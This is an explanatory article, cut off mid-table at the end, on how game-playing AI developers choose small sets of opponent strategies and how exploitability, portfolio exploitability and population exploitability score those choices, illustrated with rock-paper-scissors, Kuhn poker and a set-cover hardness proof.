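# Choosing a small set of opponent strategies to train against in game-playing AI, and how exploitability judges the choice

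## Games, best responses and exploitability

Programs that play games such as poker, Go and StarCraft get much of their skill from practice games, and their opponents in those games shape how they play. In large games, an opponent can play in far more ways than a program could meet in training. Developers therefore pick a small set of opponents: a few hand-written playing styles, saved copies of the program from earlier in its training, or counter-strategies that an algorithm computes during training. A program that does well against the whole set can still lose badly to an opponent outside it. Researchers measure that risk with exploitability, a quantity from game theory that has its clearest meaning when two players have exactly opposed interests.

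### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so their payoffs always add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the winner gets 1 point, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players 0. The payoff matrix below lists the row player's payoff for every pair of choices. The column player's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

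| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a complete plan for playing the game that leaves nothing to chance. Rock-paper-scissors involves a single decision, so it has just three pure strategies: always Rock, always Paper and always Scissors. A mixed strategy picks among the pure ones at random with fixed probabilities, and the uniform mixture gives each a probability of one third. (Machine-learning researchers usually write "policy" for strategy.)

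A best response is a strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent strategy. Paper is the best response to always-Rock and earns 1. It is also the best response to an opponent who plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, because Paper earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, while Rock earns 0 and Scissors loses 1/4. Every reply to the uniform mixture earns 0, so every reply is a best response. A mixed reply earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, so it can never beat the best of them, and checking the pure strategies is enough to find a best response.

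A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Always-Rock against always-Paper fails the test, because the Rock player would do better with Scissors. Two uniform mixtures pass it. In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give the row player the same payoff, the game's value, which in rock-paper-scissors is 0. Writing u(σ, τ) for the row player's expected payoff when she plays σ and her opponent plays τ, the value v satisfies

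v = max over σ of min over τ of u(σ, τ) = min over τ of max over σ of u(σ, τ).

The middle expression is the most she can secure if her opponent learns her strategy and replies as well as possible. The right-hand one is the least her opponent can hold her to if she learns his strategy and does the same. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the two are equal. This makes the equilibrium worth computing, because she can announce an equilibrium strategy in advance and lose nothing by it. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes such play as "perfect defence", but it is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. The uniform mixture breaks even against both a world champion and someone who always plays Rock.

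### Exploitability and its conventions

The exploitability of a strategy σ is the gap between the game's value and what σ earns against its best-responding opponent:

exploitability(σ) = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ).

Always-Rock earns −1 against Paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible in this game. The uniform mixture earns 0 against every strategy, so its exploitability is 0. The half-Rock mixture above loses 1/4 to Paper, and its exploitability is 1/4.

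This definition scores one player's strategy, and Drabent, Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Understanding Optimal Portfolios of Strategies for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Games*, use it to grade a portfolio, the small set of strategies to which the opponent is confined while the player's strategy is computed. Many other papers score a pair of strategies, one for each player, and they do not all do it the same way. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library of games and learning algorithms, gives the name NashConv to the sum of the two players' losses and the name exploitability to that sum divided by the number of players. Schmid and colleagues also report the average. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) applies the word "exploitability" to the undivided sum, and *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium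 Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes the larger of the two losses. The same pair of strategies can thus have several "exploitabilities":

| Convention | Both play always-Rock | One plays always-Rock, the other the uniform mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's own loss | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Sum (NashConv) | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

The sum and the average are popular because researchers can compute them without knowing the game's value, v. The row player's loss is v minus her worst-case payoff, and the column player's loss is the most a row player could earn against him, minus v. Adding the two losses cancels v. However, neither the sum nor the average shows which of the two strategies is the weak one.

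Some poker papers give results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) and others in thousandths of a big blind per hand. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a reproduction study, had to convert published results to one scale before comparing them. A reader can check the scale against a simple case in *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), which lists a NashConv of 1.50 big blinds for a two-player poker strategy that always folds. This strategy loses half a big blind from one seat and a whole one from the other. These losses add up to 1.50 big blinds, but their average is 0.75, or 750 thousandths, so a reader who mistook the 1.50 for an average would think the strategy twice as bad as it is.

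In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy with exploitability ε earns at least the game's value minus ε against every opponent, because the best response is by definition the opponent strategy that gives it the lowest payoff. This guarantee does not carry over to games with more players. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) constructs a three-player game in which one player can safely leave himself undefended at equilibrium, since neither rival gains by attacking him alone, but he loses heavily if both attack at once.

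Even with two players, exploitability measures only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. Match results, however, can hide serious weaknesses. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, the same researchers trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning method, and it lost 0.72 chips per game to a near-equilibrium strategy. Its NashConv was 4.78, an average of 2.39 per seat, which is slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who acts at random. The match didn't reveal this because the near-equilibrium strategy was limiting its own losses and wasn't tailored to exploit the agent's weaknesses.

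### Why nobody can list every strategy

Training against every pure strategy is easy when there are only three. But a pure strategy specifies an action at every decision point the player might reach, so each added decision point multiplies the number of strategies by the number of actions available there. Ten decision points with two actions each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure strategies, and twenty give over a million.

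In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough to solve completely. Each player puts in one unit and draws one card from a pack of three, numbered 1 to 3. The first player passes or bets one more unit, and then the second player has the same choice. If the first player passes and the second bets, the first player gets another turn to match the bet or pass. A player who passes after a bet loses the stake. Otherwise, the higher card wins.

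For each card, the first player can pass both times, pass and then match a bet, or bet at once. With three cards, that gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure strategies. The second player needs an answer to a pass and an answer to a bet for each card, so there are four combinations per card and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pure strategies. No hand of this toy game lasts more than three moves, but its payoff matrix has 27 × 64 = 1,728 entries. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) counts six decision points for each player, which would give each of them 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. The first player's total drops to 27 because there is no second turn to plan for after betting at once.

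Kuhn found that the game is worth −1/18 of a unit per hand to the first player, so the value in the exploitability formula is not zero here. A first player who always passes loses one unit every hand to an opponent who always bets. Her exploitability is −1/18 − (−1) = 17/18, slightly less than the unit she loses, because even perfect play from her seat loses a little on average.

With more cards, there are soon too many pure strategies to list. *What game are we playing?* (2018) gives 2²ⁿ pure strategies per player for a similar one-card game with n cards. That is about a million with ten cards and about 2 × 10³¹ with a full pack of 52.

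These counts overstate the difficulty in one respect, because a player can describe a mixed strategy without listing plans, by giving the probability of each action at each decision point. Farina's notes set out the classical result that such probabilities can reproduce the effect of any mixed strategy if players never forget what they have seen and done. A related shorthand needs only 4n numbers in the one-card game, or 208 for the full pack. Algorithms that use these descriptions can solve games with too many plans to list. But they still have to deal with every decision point, and real games have too many. Timbers and colleagues put two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes at roughly 10¹⁴ decision points and the no-limit version at around 10¹⁶⁰. Computing an exact best response is barely feasible at the smaller size and infeasible at the larger, where researchers can only estimate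 exploitability. Limiting the opponent to a few strategies is one way to make such a large game manageable.

### Why training against the latest version goes round in circles

The smallest opponent set has one member, as in the simplest form of self-play, where a program trains only against its most recent version. In Rock Paper Scissors, a learner that starts with always-Rock and computes an exact best response each time will switch to Paper, then Scissors, then back to Rock. Each new version beats the one before it in every game, but exploitability stays at 1, so the win rate against the previous version doesn't show whether the learner is becoming less exploitable.

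*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the failure to the assumption that a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, a property called transitivity. This assumption holds well enough in some games. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached master level at Go through self-play against only its current version. Cycles are common in games where players move simultaneously or hide information, as in poker and StarCraft.

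The classical remedy is fictitious play, proposed by George Brown in 1951, in which the learner responds to the average of all past strategies instead of the last one. If play starts again from Rock, the first response is still Paper. The opponent is now half Rock and half Paper, and against that mixture Paper earns 1/2 and Scissors earns 0, so the learner stays with Paper. After one Rock and two Papers, Paper and Scissors tie at 1/3. If the learner settles ties by switching, the sequence runs Rock, Paper, Paper, Scissors, Scissors, Scissors, Rock, Rock, Rock, and continues in threes. The newest response still rotates, but the average of all the responses does not, and its exploitability after N rounds is exactly 1/N. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Fictitious play works because the learner keeps its old opponents,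 so if it drifts too far towards Scissors, it still has to face the stored Rocks.

Learned strategies behave similarly. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports an experiment on a repeated form of rock-paper-scissors in which agents trained only against their latest version cycled between beating and losing to their own earlier checkpoints (saved copies). Agents that drew opponents evenly from their whole history did not. Dropping the older half of the history made the newest agent exploitable by earlier ones again, so it matters which old opponents stay in the set. Early in training, the checkpoints from the cycling runs, though individually poor players, did well as a group against those from the other methods. This was probably because the cycle had quickly produced a Rock, a Paper and a Scissors, and a mixture of those three can play the equilibrium.

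Current systems often mix training against the latest version with training against the full history. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the agent faces the newest checkpoint with a fixed probability and otherwise faces an older one, each equally likely. Raising that probability gives the agent more practice against strong recent opponents but less variety.

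### What each extra opponent costs

The first reason not to keep every opponent is that training games are limited. A learner with 10,000 games can play 1,000 against each of ten opponents but only 100 against each of a hundred, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, warn that the resulting best response may then do badly against some of them. The learner also gains little from many of those games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) observes that a learner that samples all its past opponents evenly spends much of its time beating ones it outgrew long ago.

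Methods that weigh their opponents more carefully require games beyond those used for training. Double oracle and its reinforcement-learning descendant PSRO, which grow a set of strategies by repeatedly adding best responses, normally need a table of how every stored strategy fares against every other, and in a large game the table can only be filled in by playing. Liu and colleagues state that going from M − 1 to M strategies for each of N players takes (Mᴺ − (M−1)ᴺ) × K games, where K is the number of games per table entry. In their example, with four players, ten strategies each and K = 1,000, this is about 3.4 million games, compared with about 10,000 to train one best response.

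The problem is less severe with two players than with four, because the formula shrinks to (2M − 1) × K. At 1,000 games per entry, adding the tenth strategy for each side takes 19,000 evaluation games, about as many as training the two new best responses. Adding the hundredth takes 199,000, roughly ten times as many as the training. Liu and colleagues say that existing methods often go past 100 rounds, even on Leduc poker. The experiments in *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) used 3,000 games per entry for the standard version of PSRO. At that rate, filling a ten-by-ten table takes 300,000 games.

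## What training against a restricted opponent does, and how the result is scored

These demands favour small opponent sets. Drabent and colleagues isolate the weakness that a small set can leave in a player by using games small enough to write out as a payoff table, and an exact solver instead of a learning program. The solver rules out insufficient training as a cause, so any loss comes from the choice of opponents or from how the solver chooses between equally good replies to them.

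### From portfolio to score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a portfolio P of k strategies for the opponent. A pure portfolio holds only pure strategies, while a mixed portfolio may also hold mixed ones.
2. Set up the restricted game. The player keeps all her actions, but the opponent can use only the strategies in P, or randomise among them.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game and keep the player's half of it, σₚ.
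4. Release the opponent, who now knows σₚ and may answer with any strategy in the full game.
5. Compare what σₚ earns against his best response with the game's value, v.

The resulting loss is the portfolio's exploitability:

portfolio exploitability(P) = v − min over τ of u(σₚ, τ).

Here τ ranges over all the opponent's strategies, including those outside P. The formula is the ordinary exploitability of σₚ, so a portfolio is good if it leads the player to a strategy that is hard to exploit. The best portfolio of size k gives the lowest exploitability. *In the Search for Optimal Portfolios of Counterstrategies* poses the same problem for small games, and Drabent and colleagues prove that finding the best portfolio is NP-hard.

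The player's score in the restricted game is a poor measure of her real strength. Taking options away from the opponent can't hurt her, so the restricted game is worth at least v to her, and usually more.

### One, two and three opponents in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0, so a strategy's exploitability is the amount it loses to a best-responding opponent. The notation (0, 2/3, 1/3) means never playing Rock, playing Paper two thirds of the time and playing Scissors one third of the time.

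With the portfolio {Rock}, the player learns to always play Paper and wins every training game. When the opponent is no longer restricted to the portfolio, it switches to Scissors and the player loses every game. The player's exploitability is therefore 1, the same as if she had never trained and always played Rock.

With {Rock, Paper}, she has no use for Rock, because Paper does better against both opponents. If she plays Paper with probability p and Scissors with probability s, she earns p − s against Rock and s against Paper. The opponent will choose whichever is lower, so she does best by making them equal, which gives p = 2s and the strategy (0, 2/3, 1/3). This earns her 1/3 per game in training. When the opponent is no longer restricted, it plays Scissors, which ties with her Scissors and beats her Paper, so she loses 2/3 per game.

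A mixed portfolio of the same size can do better. Drabent and colleagues use the pair (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), against which the player's payoffs are as follows:

| | Against (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Against (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | −1/2 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 1/2 |

Scissors earns more than Rock in both columns, so she again drops Rock. Her mixture of Paper and Scissors earns p/2 in the first column and (s − p)/2 in the second. These are equal when s = 2p, which gives (0, 1/3, 2/3) and a training score of 1/6. A released opponent can win at most 1/3 per game from her, by playing either Rock or Scissors. The exploitability has halved because the opponents now sometimes play Scissors, so she can't rely as heavily on Paper.

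When the portfolio contains all three actions, the restricted game is the full game, so the player learns the uniform mixture, which has an exploitability of 0.

| Portfolio | Strategy learned | Score in training | Score after release | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {Rock} | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| {Rock, Paper} | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| {(1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2)} | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
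| {Rock, Paper, Scissors} | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training score falls as the portfolio improves, so a developer who chose by training score would pick the worst portfolio in the table.

Pure portfolios are a special case of mixed ones, so the best mixed portfolio of a given size is never worse than the best pure one. The comparison above proves that it is sometimes strictly better. However, the opponent can already randomise among the strategies in the portfolio, so adding (1/2, 1/2, 0) to {Rock, Paper} would change nothing.

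### When the restricted game has several equilibria

Each portfolio in the table leads to exactly one strategy for the player, but the portfolio that contains only the uniform mixture does not. Every reply to that mixture earns 0, so every player strategy is part of an equilibrium of the restricted game. The exploitability of the result can therefore be anywhere from 0, if the solver returns the uniform mixture, to 1, if it returns always-Rock.

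*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) describes the same difficulty in a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the stakes whenever someone plays Scissors. The equilibrium is to play Rock and Paper with probability 2/5 each and Scissors with probability 1/5. A player who assumes that her opponent will stick to it also earns 0 whatever she does. A perfect opponent can therefore be useless for training, because he never punishes a mistake. The paper's remedy, developed for poker, lets the opponent choose among several strategies.

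A portfolio thus has a definite exploitability only together with a rule for equilibrium selection. Drabent and colleagues consider four:

- Pessimistic selection takes the equilibrium strategy that does worst against the released opponent.
- Optimistic selection takes the one that does best.
- Maximum-entropy selection takes the most evenly spread equilibrium.
- The fourth rule takes whatever the solver Regret Matching+ returns.

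For the single uniform opponent, the pessimistic score is 1 and the other three are 0. The score under any other rule lies between the pessimistic and optimistic scores, but a developer working only with the restricted game can't compute those two, because they require knowledge of the full game. The score under Regret Matching+ is closer to practice, since the standard poker algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), applies rules of this kind at each decision point.

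Regret Matching+ keeps a running total for each action of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy the solver played. It resets negative totals to zero and plays each action in proportion to its total. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version, in which the solver starts from the uniform mixture and returns to it whenever no total is positive. Against the uniform opponent, every action earns the same, so all the totals stay at zero and the solver keeps playing the uniform mixture. The player therefore learns nothing from her opponent, and her exploitability of 0 comes from the solver's starting point.

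Adding Rock to this portfolio raises the exploitability from 0 towards 1. In the first round the opponent splits his play evenly between the uniform mixture and Rock, so Paper earns 1/2 and is the only action with a positive total. The player therefore switches to always-Paper. The opponent soon finds that Rock loses to Paper while the uniform mixture breaks even, and he stays with the uniform mixture. From then on no action earns more than Paper, so she never leaves it, and her average strategy approaches always-Paper, which has an exploitability of 1. Pure portfolios can also get worse as they grow. Drabent and colleagues construct a game in which any addition to the best pair of pure strategies raises the exploitability.

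In the experiments, the selection rule sometimes matters more than the portfolio. One test game was Blotto, in which two players spread coins over several fields and try to win more fields than the other. With three fields and six coins, the best single pure opponent has an exploitability of 0.27 under Regret Matching+ but 1, the maximum, under pessimistic selection. With eight coins, a single mixed opponent has an exploitability of 0.08 under Regret Matching+ and 1 under pessimistic selection. The two scores are often close in Kuhn poker, but with a bet size of 2, the single opponent with the best Regret Matching+ score, 0.02, has a pessimistic score of 0.19. A low score under Regret Matching+ therefore predicts the result for that solver only, while a low pessimistic score holds for any solver that finds an exact equilibrium.

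Other solvers reach different equilibria. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compared several on six small games and 180 randomly generated ones. R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in every random game where the comparison was possible. CFR+, which uses Regret Matching+, reached one with lower entropy in 94% of those games. The equilibrium R-NaD reached also depended on its starting point.

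Leal found that the choice of equilibrium changed results against flawed opponents by less than 0.02. But those were equilibria of complete games, so all had zero exploitability. The equilibria of a restricted game are equally safe only against strategies in the portfolio, and their exploitability in the complete game can differ by as much as in the uniform example.

### Playing from the set instead of training against it

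A stored set of strategies can also serve as a repertoire. The player picks one of them at random at the start of each game, with probabilities worked out in advance, and it is now she who must stay within the set. A suitable measure is population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the stored strategies can reach:

population exploitability(S) = v − max over σ in mixtures of S of min over τ of u(σ, τ).

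Suppose the repertoire is {Rock, Paper}, and the player uses Rock with probability r and Paper with probability p. She earns p against Rock, −r against Paper and r − p against Scissors. She can lose only to Paper and Scissors, and she minimizes her worst loss by making those two payoffs equal, which gives p = 2r. The best mixture is therefore (1/3, 2/3, 0), which loses 1/3 to either Paper or Scissors. {Rock, Paper} scores 1/3 as a repertoire, compared with 2/3 as a set of training opponents.

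Population exploitability and portfolio exploitability both come from the same restricted game. Suppose one side in Rock-Paper-Scissors can play only Rock and Paper, while the other can play all three actions. The equilibrium strategies, in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors, are (1/3, 2/3, 0) for the restricted side and (0, 2/3, 1/3) for the free side. The restricted side loses 1/3 because it lacks Scissors, and this loss is the population exploitability. Portfolio exploitability is the 2/3 that the free side loses if it keeps the same strategy after the restriction ends.

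Many programs restrict both players, which gives a third result. If neither can use Scissors, Paper is the only sensible choice, and always playing Paper has an exploitability of 1.

| Who is limited to {Rock, Paper} | Player's strategy | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opponent | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 2/3 |
| Only the player | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 |
| Both | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

The repertoire calculation also shows why training against the mixed pair of opponents got exploitability no lower than 1/3. When the opponent has only k strategies, the restricted game always has an equilibrium in which the player uses at most k actions. Drabent and colleagues use this fact to prove a lower bound for another game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player trained against any two opponents may therefore end up using only two actions, and every such strategy has an exploitability of at least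 1/3. Under pessimistic selection, 1/3 is the lowest exploitability any pair can achieve.

A set of strategies can be good to train against but bad as a repertoire, or the reverse. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mixture alone is a perfect repertoire, with a population exploitability of 0, but it may teach a player nothing. Now suppose the opponent can also take 10 points from the player along with whichever action he chooses. The three actions that don't take the points are ideal training opponents, because they teach her the uniform mixture, which is the best she can do whether or not he takes the points. But they are a terrible repertoire for the opponent, because he gives up 10 points every game.

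### How researchers score a growing population

Population exploitability has had several names. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, trace the idea to a 2010 paper by Jordan and colleagues, who called the least exploitable combination of stored strategies the minimum-regret constrained profile. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) has a closely related measure called population effectivity. The current name comes from Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*. They average the two players' losses, as do Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, whereas Wang and colleagues add them.

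Yao and colleagues prove that adding strategies to a population never raises its population exploitability, because the player can ignore the new ones. Population exploitability is zero exactly when each player can form an equilibrium strategy by mixing stored ones. Neither property holds for portfolio exploitability, as the example with the uniform opponent shows before and after adding Rock.

The usual alternative is to restrict both players to their populations and measure the exploitability of the resulting equilibrium, and this number can go up. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give an example with three strategies, in which the second beats the first by 1 and the third beats the second by 2. A player who has only the first strategy has an exploitability of 1. After she and her opponent both add the second, the restricted equilibrium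 is to play it every time, and her exploitability rises to 2. A mixture of two thirds first and one third second would have lowered it to 2/3. (McAleer and colleagues add the two players' losses, so their figures are twice as large.)

The choice of mixture can also distort comparisons between training methods. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two methods have found the same two strategies in a three-strategy game. The exploitability per player is 1.5 for an even mixture of the two, 2 for the equilibrium of the restricted game, and about 1.22 for the best available mixture. If each method is scored with its own mixture, one looks better even though the populations are identical.

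Finding that best mixture takes a lot of computation, because testing each candidate means computing a best response to it in the full game. In large games researchers often have to use another mixture, and Wang and colleagues recommend choosing it by the same rule for every method being compared.

The least exploitable mixture is not always the best one to train the next strategy against. In experiments, *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) found that training against it did not necessarily improve learning. The mixture may hardly change when a new strategy joins the population, so the learner keeps producing similar responses.

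### Which systems use which

The poker program of Brown and colleagues uses its set of strategies as training opponents. When its search stops looking ahead, the opponent chooses among four or ten strategies for the rest of the hand, depending on the betting round. The program does not have to play any of them. Drabent and colleagues model their procedure on this kind of search, so portfolio exploitability is the relevant score.

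Portfolios of game programs are an early example of the repertoire. In *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI*, St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues (2016) made 32 versions of the Go program GnuGo by fixing its random seed, the number that determines its random choices. Each version was deterministic, so filling in the payoff table took only 32 × 32 = 1,024 games, one per pairing. They computed an equilibrium of the table and drew a seed from it at the start of each game. They did the same with 100 versions each of a chess program and a program for the board game Havannah. Always using the single best seed worked well against the original program but badly against an opponent who could repeat games and learn, while the equilibrium mixture was much more robust.

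That equilibrium protects the player only against the versions in the table. St-Pierre and colleagues therefore also tested against seeds they had not used, and they treat high exploitability as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a program plays well only against the opponents used to build it. Tavares (2017) likewise warns in *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games* that guarantees for the game of choosing programs do not carry over to the game those programs play. His StarCraft program, MegaBot, chose among three existing bots and did better in tournaments than any of them alone. It could not beat the strongest competitors, because none of the three could. Changing the probability of choosing each bot cannot fix that weakness, but population exploitability would reveal it.

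PSRO builds a population of strategies by adding learned best responses. Each new strategy trains against a mixture of the stored ones, and the final player is also a mixture of them. The early version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, did the same on a larger scale. Its agents learned by playing one another in a league, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes drawing the final agents from the league's Nash distribution, an equilibrium mixture of its members. DeepMind calls this distribution the "least exploitable" set of competitors, but computed it from games within the league. In a league of only Rock and Paper, the same calculation would select always-Paper, which loses every game to Scissors.

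## Why the best small set is hard to find

A developer could find the best opponent set of a given size by scoring every possible set, but the number of sets soon becomes too large. A hundred strategies can form about 17 trillion sets of ten. In Kuhn poker, the second player has only 64 pure strategies, which form 41,664 sets of three, yet Drabent and colleagues left sets of three out of their brute-force results because the search took more than 15 hours. They also proved that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every game unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

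### The reduction from set cover

The proof starts from set cover, a problem known to be hard. Given a list of places and several groups of those places, the task is to decide whether k of the groups together include every place. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, turned this problem into a zero-sum game to show that finding an equilibrium that uses few strategies is NP-hard. Drabent and colleagues reuse that game for opponent sets.

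The game works like hide-and-seek. The player hides in one place and the opponent searches one group of places. She loses 1 to him if his group includes her hiding place, and nothing otherwise. Instead of hiding, she can accept a loss of 1/k. He also has a safe action that earns him 1/(2n) whatever she does, where n is the number of his pure strategies.

Suppose there are four places and three groups: A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4} and C = {2, 3}. With the safe action, n is 4. For k = 2, the player pays these amounts:

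| | A | B | C | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hide in 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Hide in 2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| **Hide in 3** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| **Hide in 4** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Pay the fee** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

A and B together cover every place. An opponent who searches each of them half the time earns at least 1/2, and she can limit him to 1/2 by paying the fee, so she pays 1/2 at equilibrium. A and C miss place 4. If he can use only A and C in training, she hides in 4 and pays nothing. Once that restriction is lifted, he searches B and she pays 1 every time. This is 1/2 more than she pays at equilibrium, so the exploitability of {A, C} is 1/2.

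The threshold of 1/(2n) in the theorem comes from the safe action. If k groups cover every place, they guarantee the opponent at least 1/k, which is at least 1/n. If they miss a place, she can keep his payoff to 0, although the safe action would have earned him 1/(2n). Drabent and colleagues conclude that a portfolio's exploitability can fall below 1/(2n) only if its groups cover every place. An algorithm that always found the best portfolio would therefore solve set cover.

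Their proof is a sketch with a gap. It counts what the opponent loses by being restricted, whereas portfolio exploitability is what the player loses once the opponent is no longer restricted. Under pessimistic selection, this difference matters even in this small example. Against {A, B}, the player also loses 1/2 if she hides in 2 half the time and in 3 the other half, so in training this is as good as paying the fee. But an unrestricted opponent then searches C and catches her every time.

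If the fee is lowered slightly to 0.49, paying it is her only equilibrium strategy against {A, B}, so the exploitability is 0 under any selection rule. If a portfolio misses a place, she may still choose to always hide there, and after release she pays 1, which is 0.51 more than the game's value. The same change works for any k ≥ 2, with a fee just below 1/k. For pure portfolios under pessimistic selection, it is therefore NP-hard even to tell whether the best exploitability is 0 or more than half the payoff range (the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs).

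The reduction doesn't work for mixed portfolios. With the lower fee, a single opponent who searches A half the time and B the other half is enough to make the player pay the fee, and paying it makes her unexploitable.

### What the hardness result means in practice

When the payoff table is small enough to write out, linear programming solves the whole game in polynomial time. Choosing the best small set of opponents for such a game is harder than solving it. A developer would only want a small set for a game too large to solve directly, where an exact search for the best set is even less feasible.

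However, NP-hardness describes the worst case. Gilboa and Zemel note that their results apply to exact algorithms on the hardest inputs, and that typical cases or approximate answers might be easy. Some games are easy. In a three-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, Drabent and colleagues found that a single randomly drawn mixed opponent had an exploitability of 0. But in Blotto with six coins, random sets of one to three mixed opponents had exploitability between 0.94 and the maximum of 1 under Regret Matching+.

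*Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) studies the related problem of finding the smallest part of a game that is enough to prove that a pair of strategies is close to equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm prove that it is NP-hard to approximate the size of that part to within a logarithmic factor, but in their experiments they often found very small parts that were enough, even in infinite games.

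The difficulty also depends on k, the size of the set. For a fixed k, the number of candidate sets grows only polynomially with the number of strategies, so an exhaustive search for the best pair can be practical when a search for the best ten is not. When exhaustive search is impractical, developers need heuristics, and two of the most natural ones can fail badly.

### Equilibrium strategies can be poor opponents

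The strategies that a perfect opponent would use can be a bad portfolio to train against, even though they seem a sensible choice. These strategies are the support of an equilibrium strategy, meaning the pure strategies it plays with positive probability. Drabent and colleagues show the problem with the following game, where the entries are the row player's payoffs and d is a small positive number.

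| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | d | 1/2 |
| **Row 2** | d | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The value of the game is 1/2. The row player can guarantee it by playing rows 1 and 2 half the time each, which earns (1 + d)/2 against either of the first two columns and 1/2 against the third. Her opponent can hold her to 1/2 only by always playing column 3, so the support of his equilibrium strategy is that one column.

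If she trains against column 3 alone, every row earns 1/2, so she has no reason to avoid row 3. Under pessimistic selection she plays row 3, and an opponent no longer restricted to column 3 switches to column 1 or 2, where she earns 0. Her exploitability is 1/2, which is half the payoff range.

A more favorable selection rule may not help much. Under the maximum-entropy rule, the row player plays each of the three rows equally often, so she earns (1 + d)/3 against column 1, and her exploitability is just under 1/6. But if the game has 18 identical copies of row 3 instead of one, she plays a bad row 90% of the time, and her exploitability is about 0.45. Regret Matching+ gives the same result if it starts from the uniform mixture.

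The two columns that the equilibrium never uses are much better opponents. Against columns 1 and 2, the only equilibrium strategy is to play rows 1 and 2 equally, which is safe in the full game. With d = 0.1, the pessimistic scores are:

| Opponent set | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Column 1 or column 2 alone | 0.4 |
| Column 3 alone (the equilibrium support) | 0.5 |
| Column 3 with column 1 or column 2 | 0.45 |
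| Columns 1 and 2 | 0 |

The size of the support also doesn't determine how many columns are needed. The support has one column, but no single column brings exploitability down to 0. Like the uniform opponent in rock-paper-scissors, column 3 never punishes a mistake.

Double oracle can return such a set because it stops once it finds an equilibrium. In the Goofspiel experiment, the first opponent strategy it chose had a pessimistic exploitability of 1, although another pure strategy scored 0. Drabent and colleagues say it failed because it relies on equilibrium support, and the best portfolio in that game lies outside that support.

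### Adding opponents one at a time can make things worse

Another natural method is to start with a good small set and keep adding whichever strategy helps most. In the table above, adding column 3 to column 1 already raises exploitability from 0.4 to 0.45. Drabent and colleagues give a game in which every possible addition to a pair does harm:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
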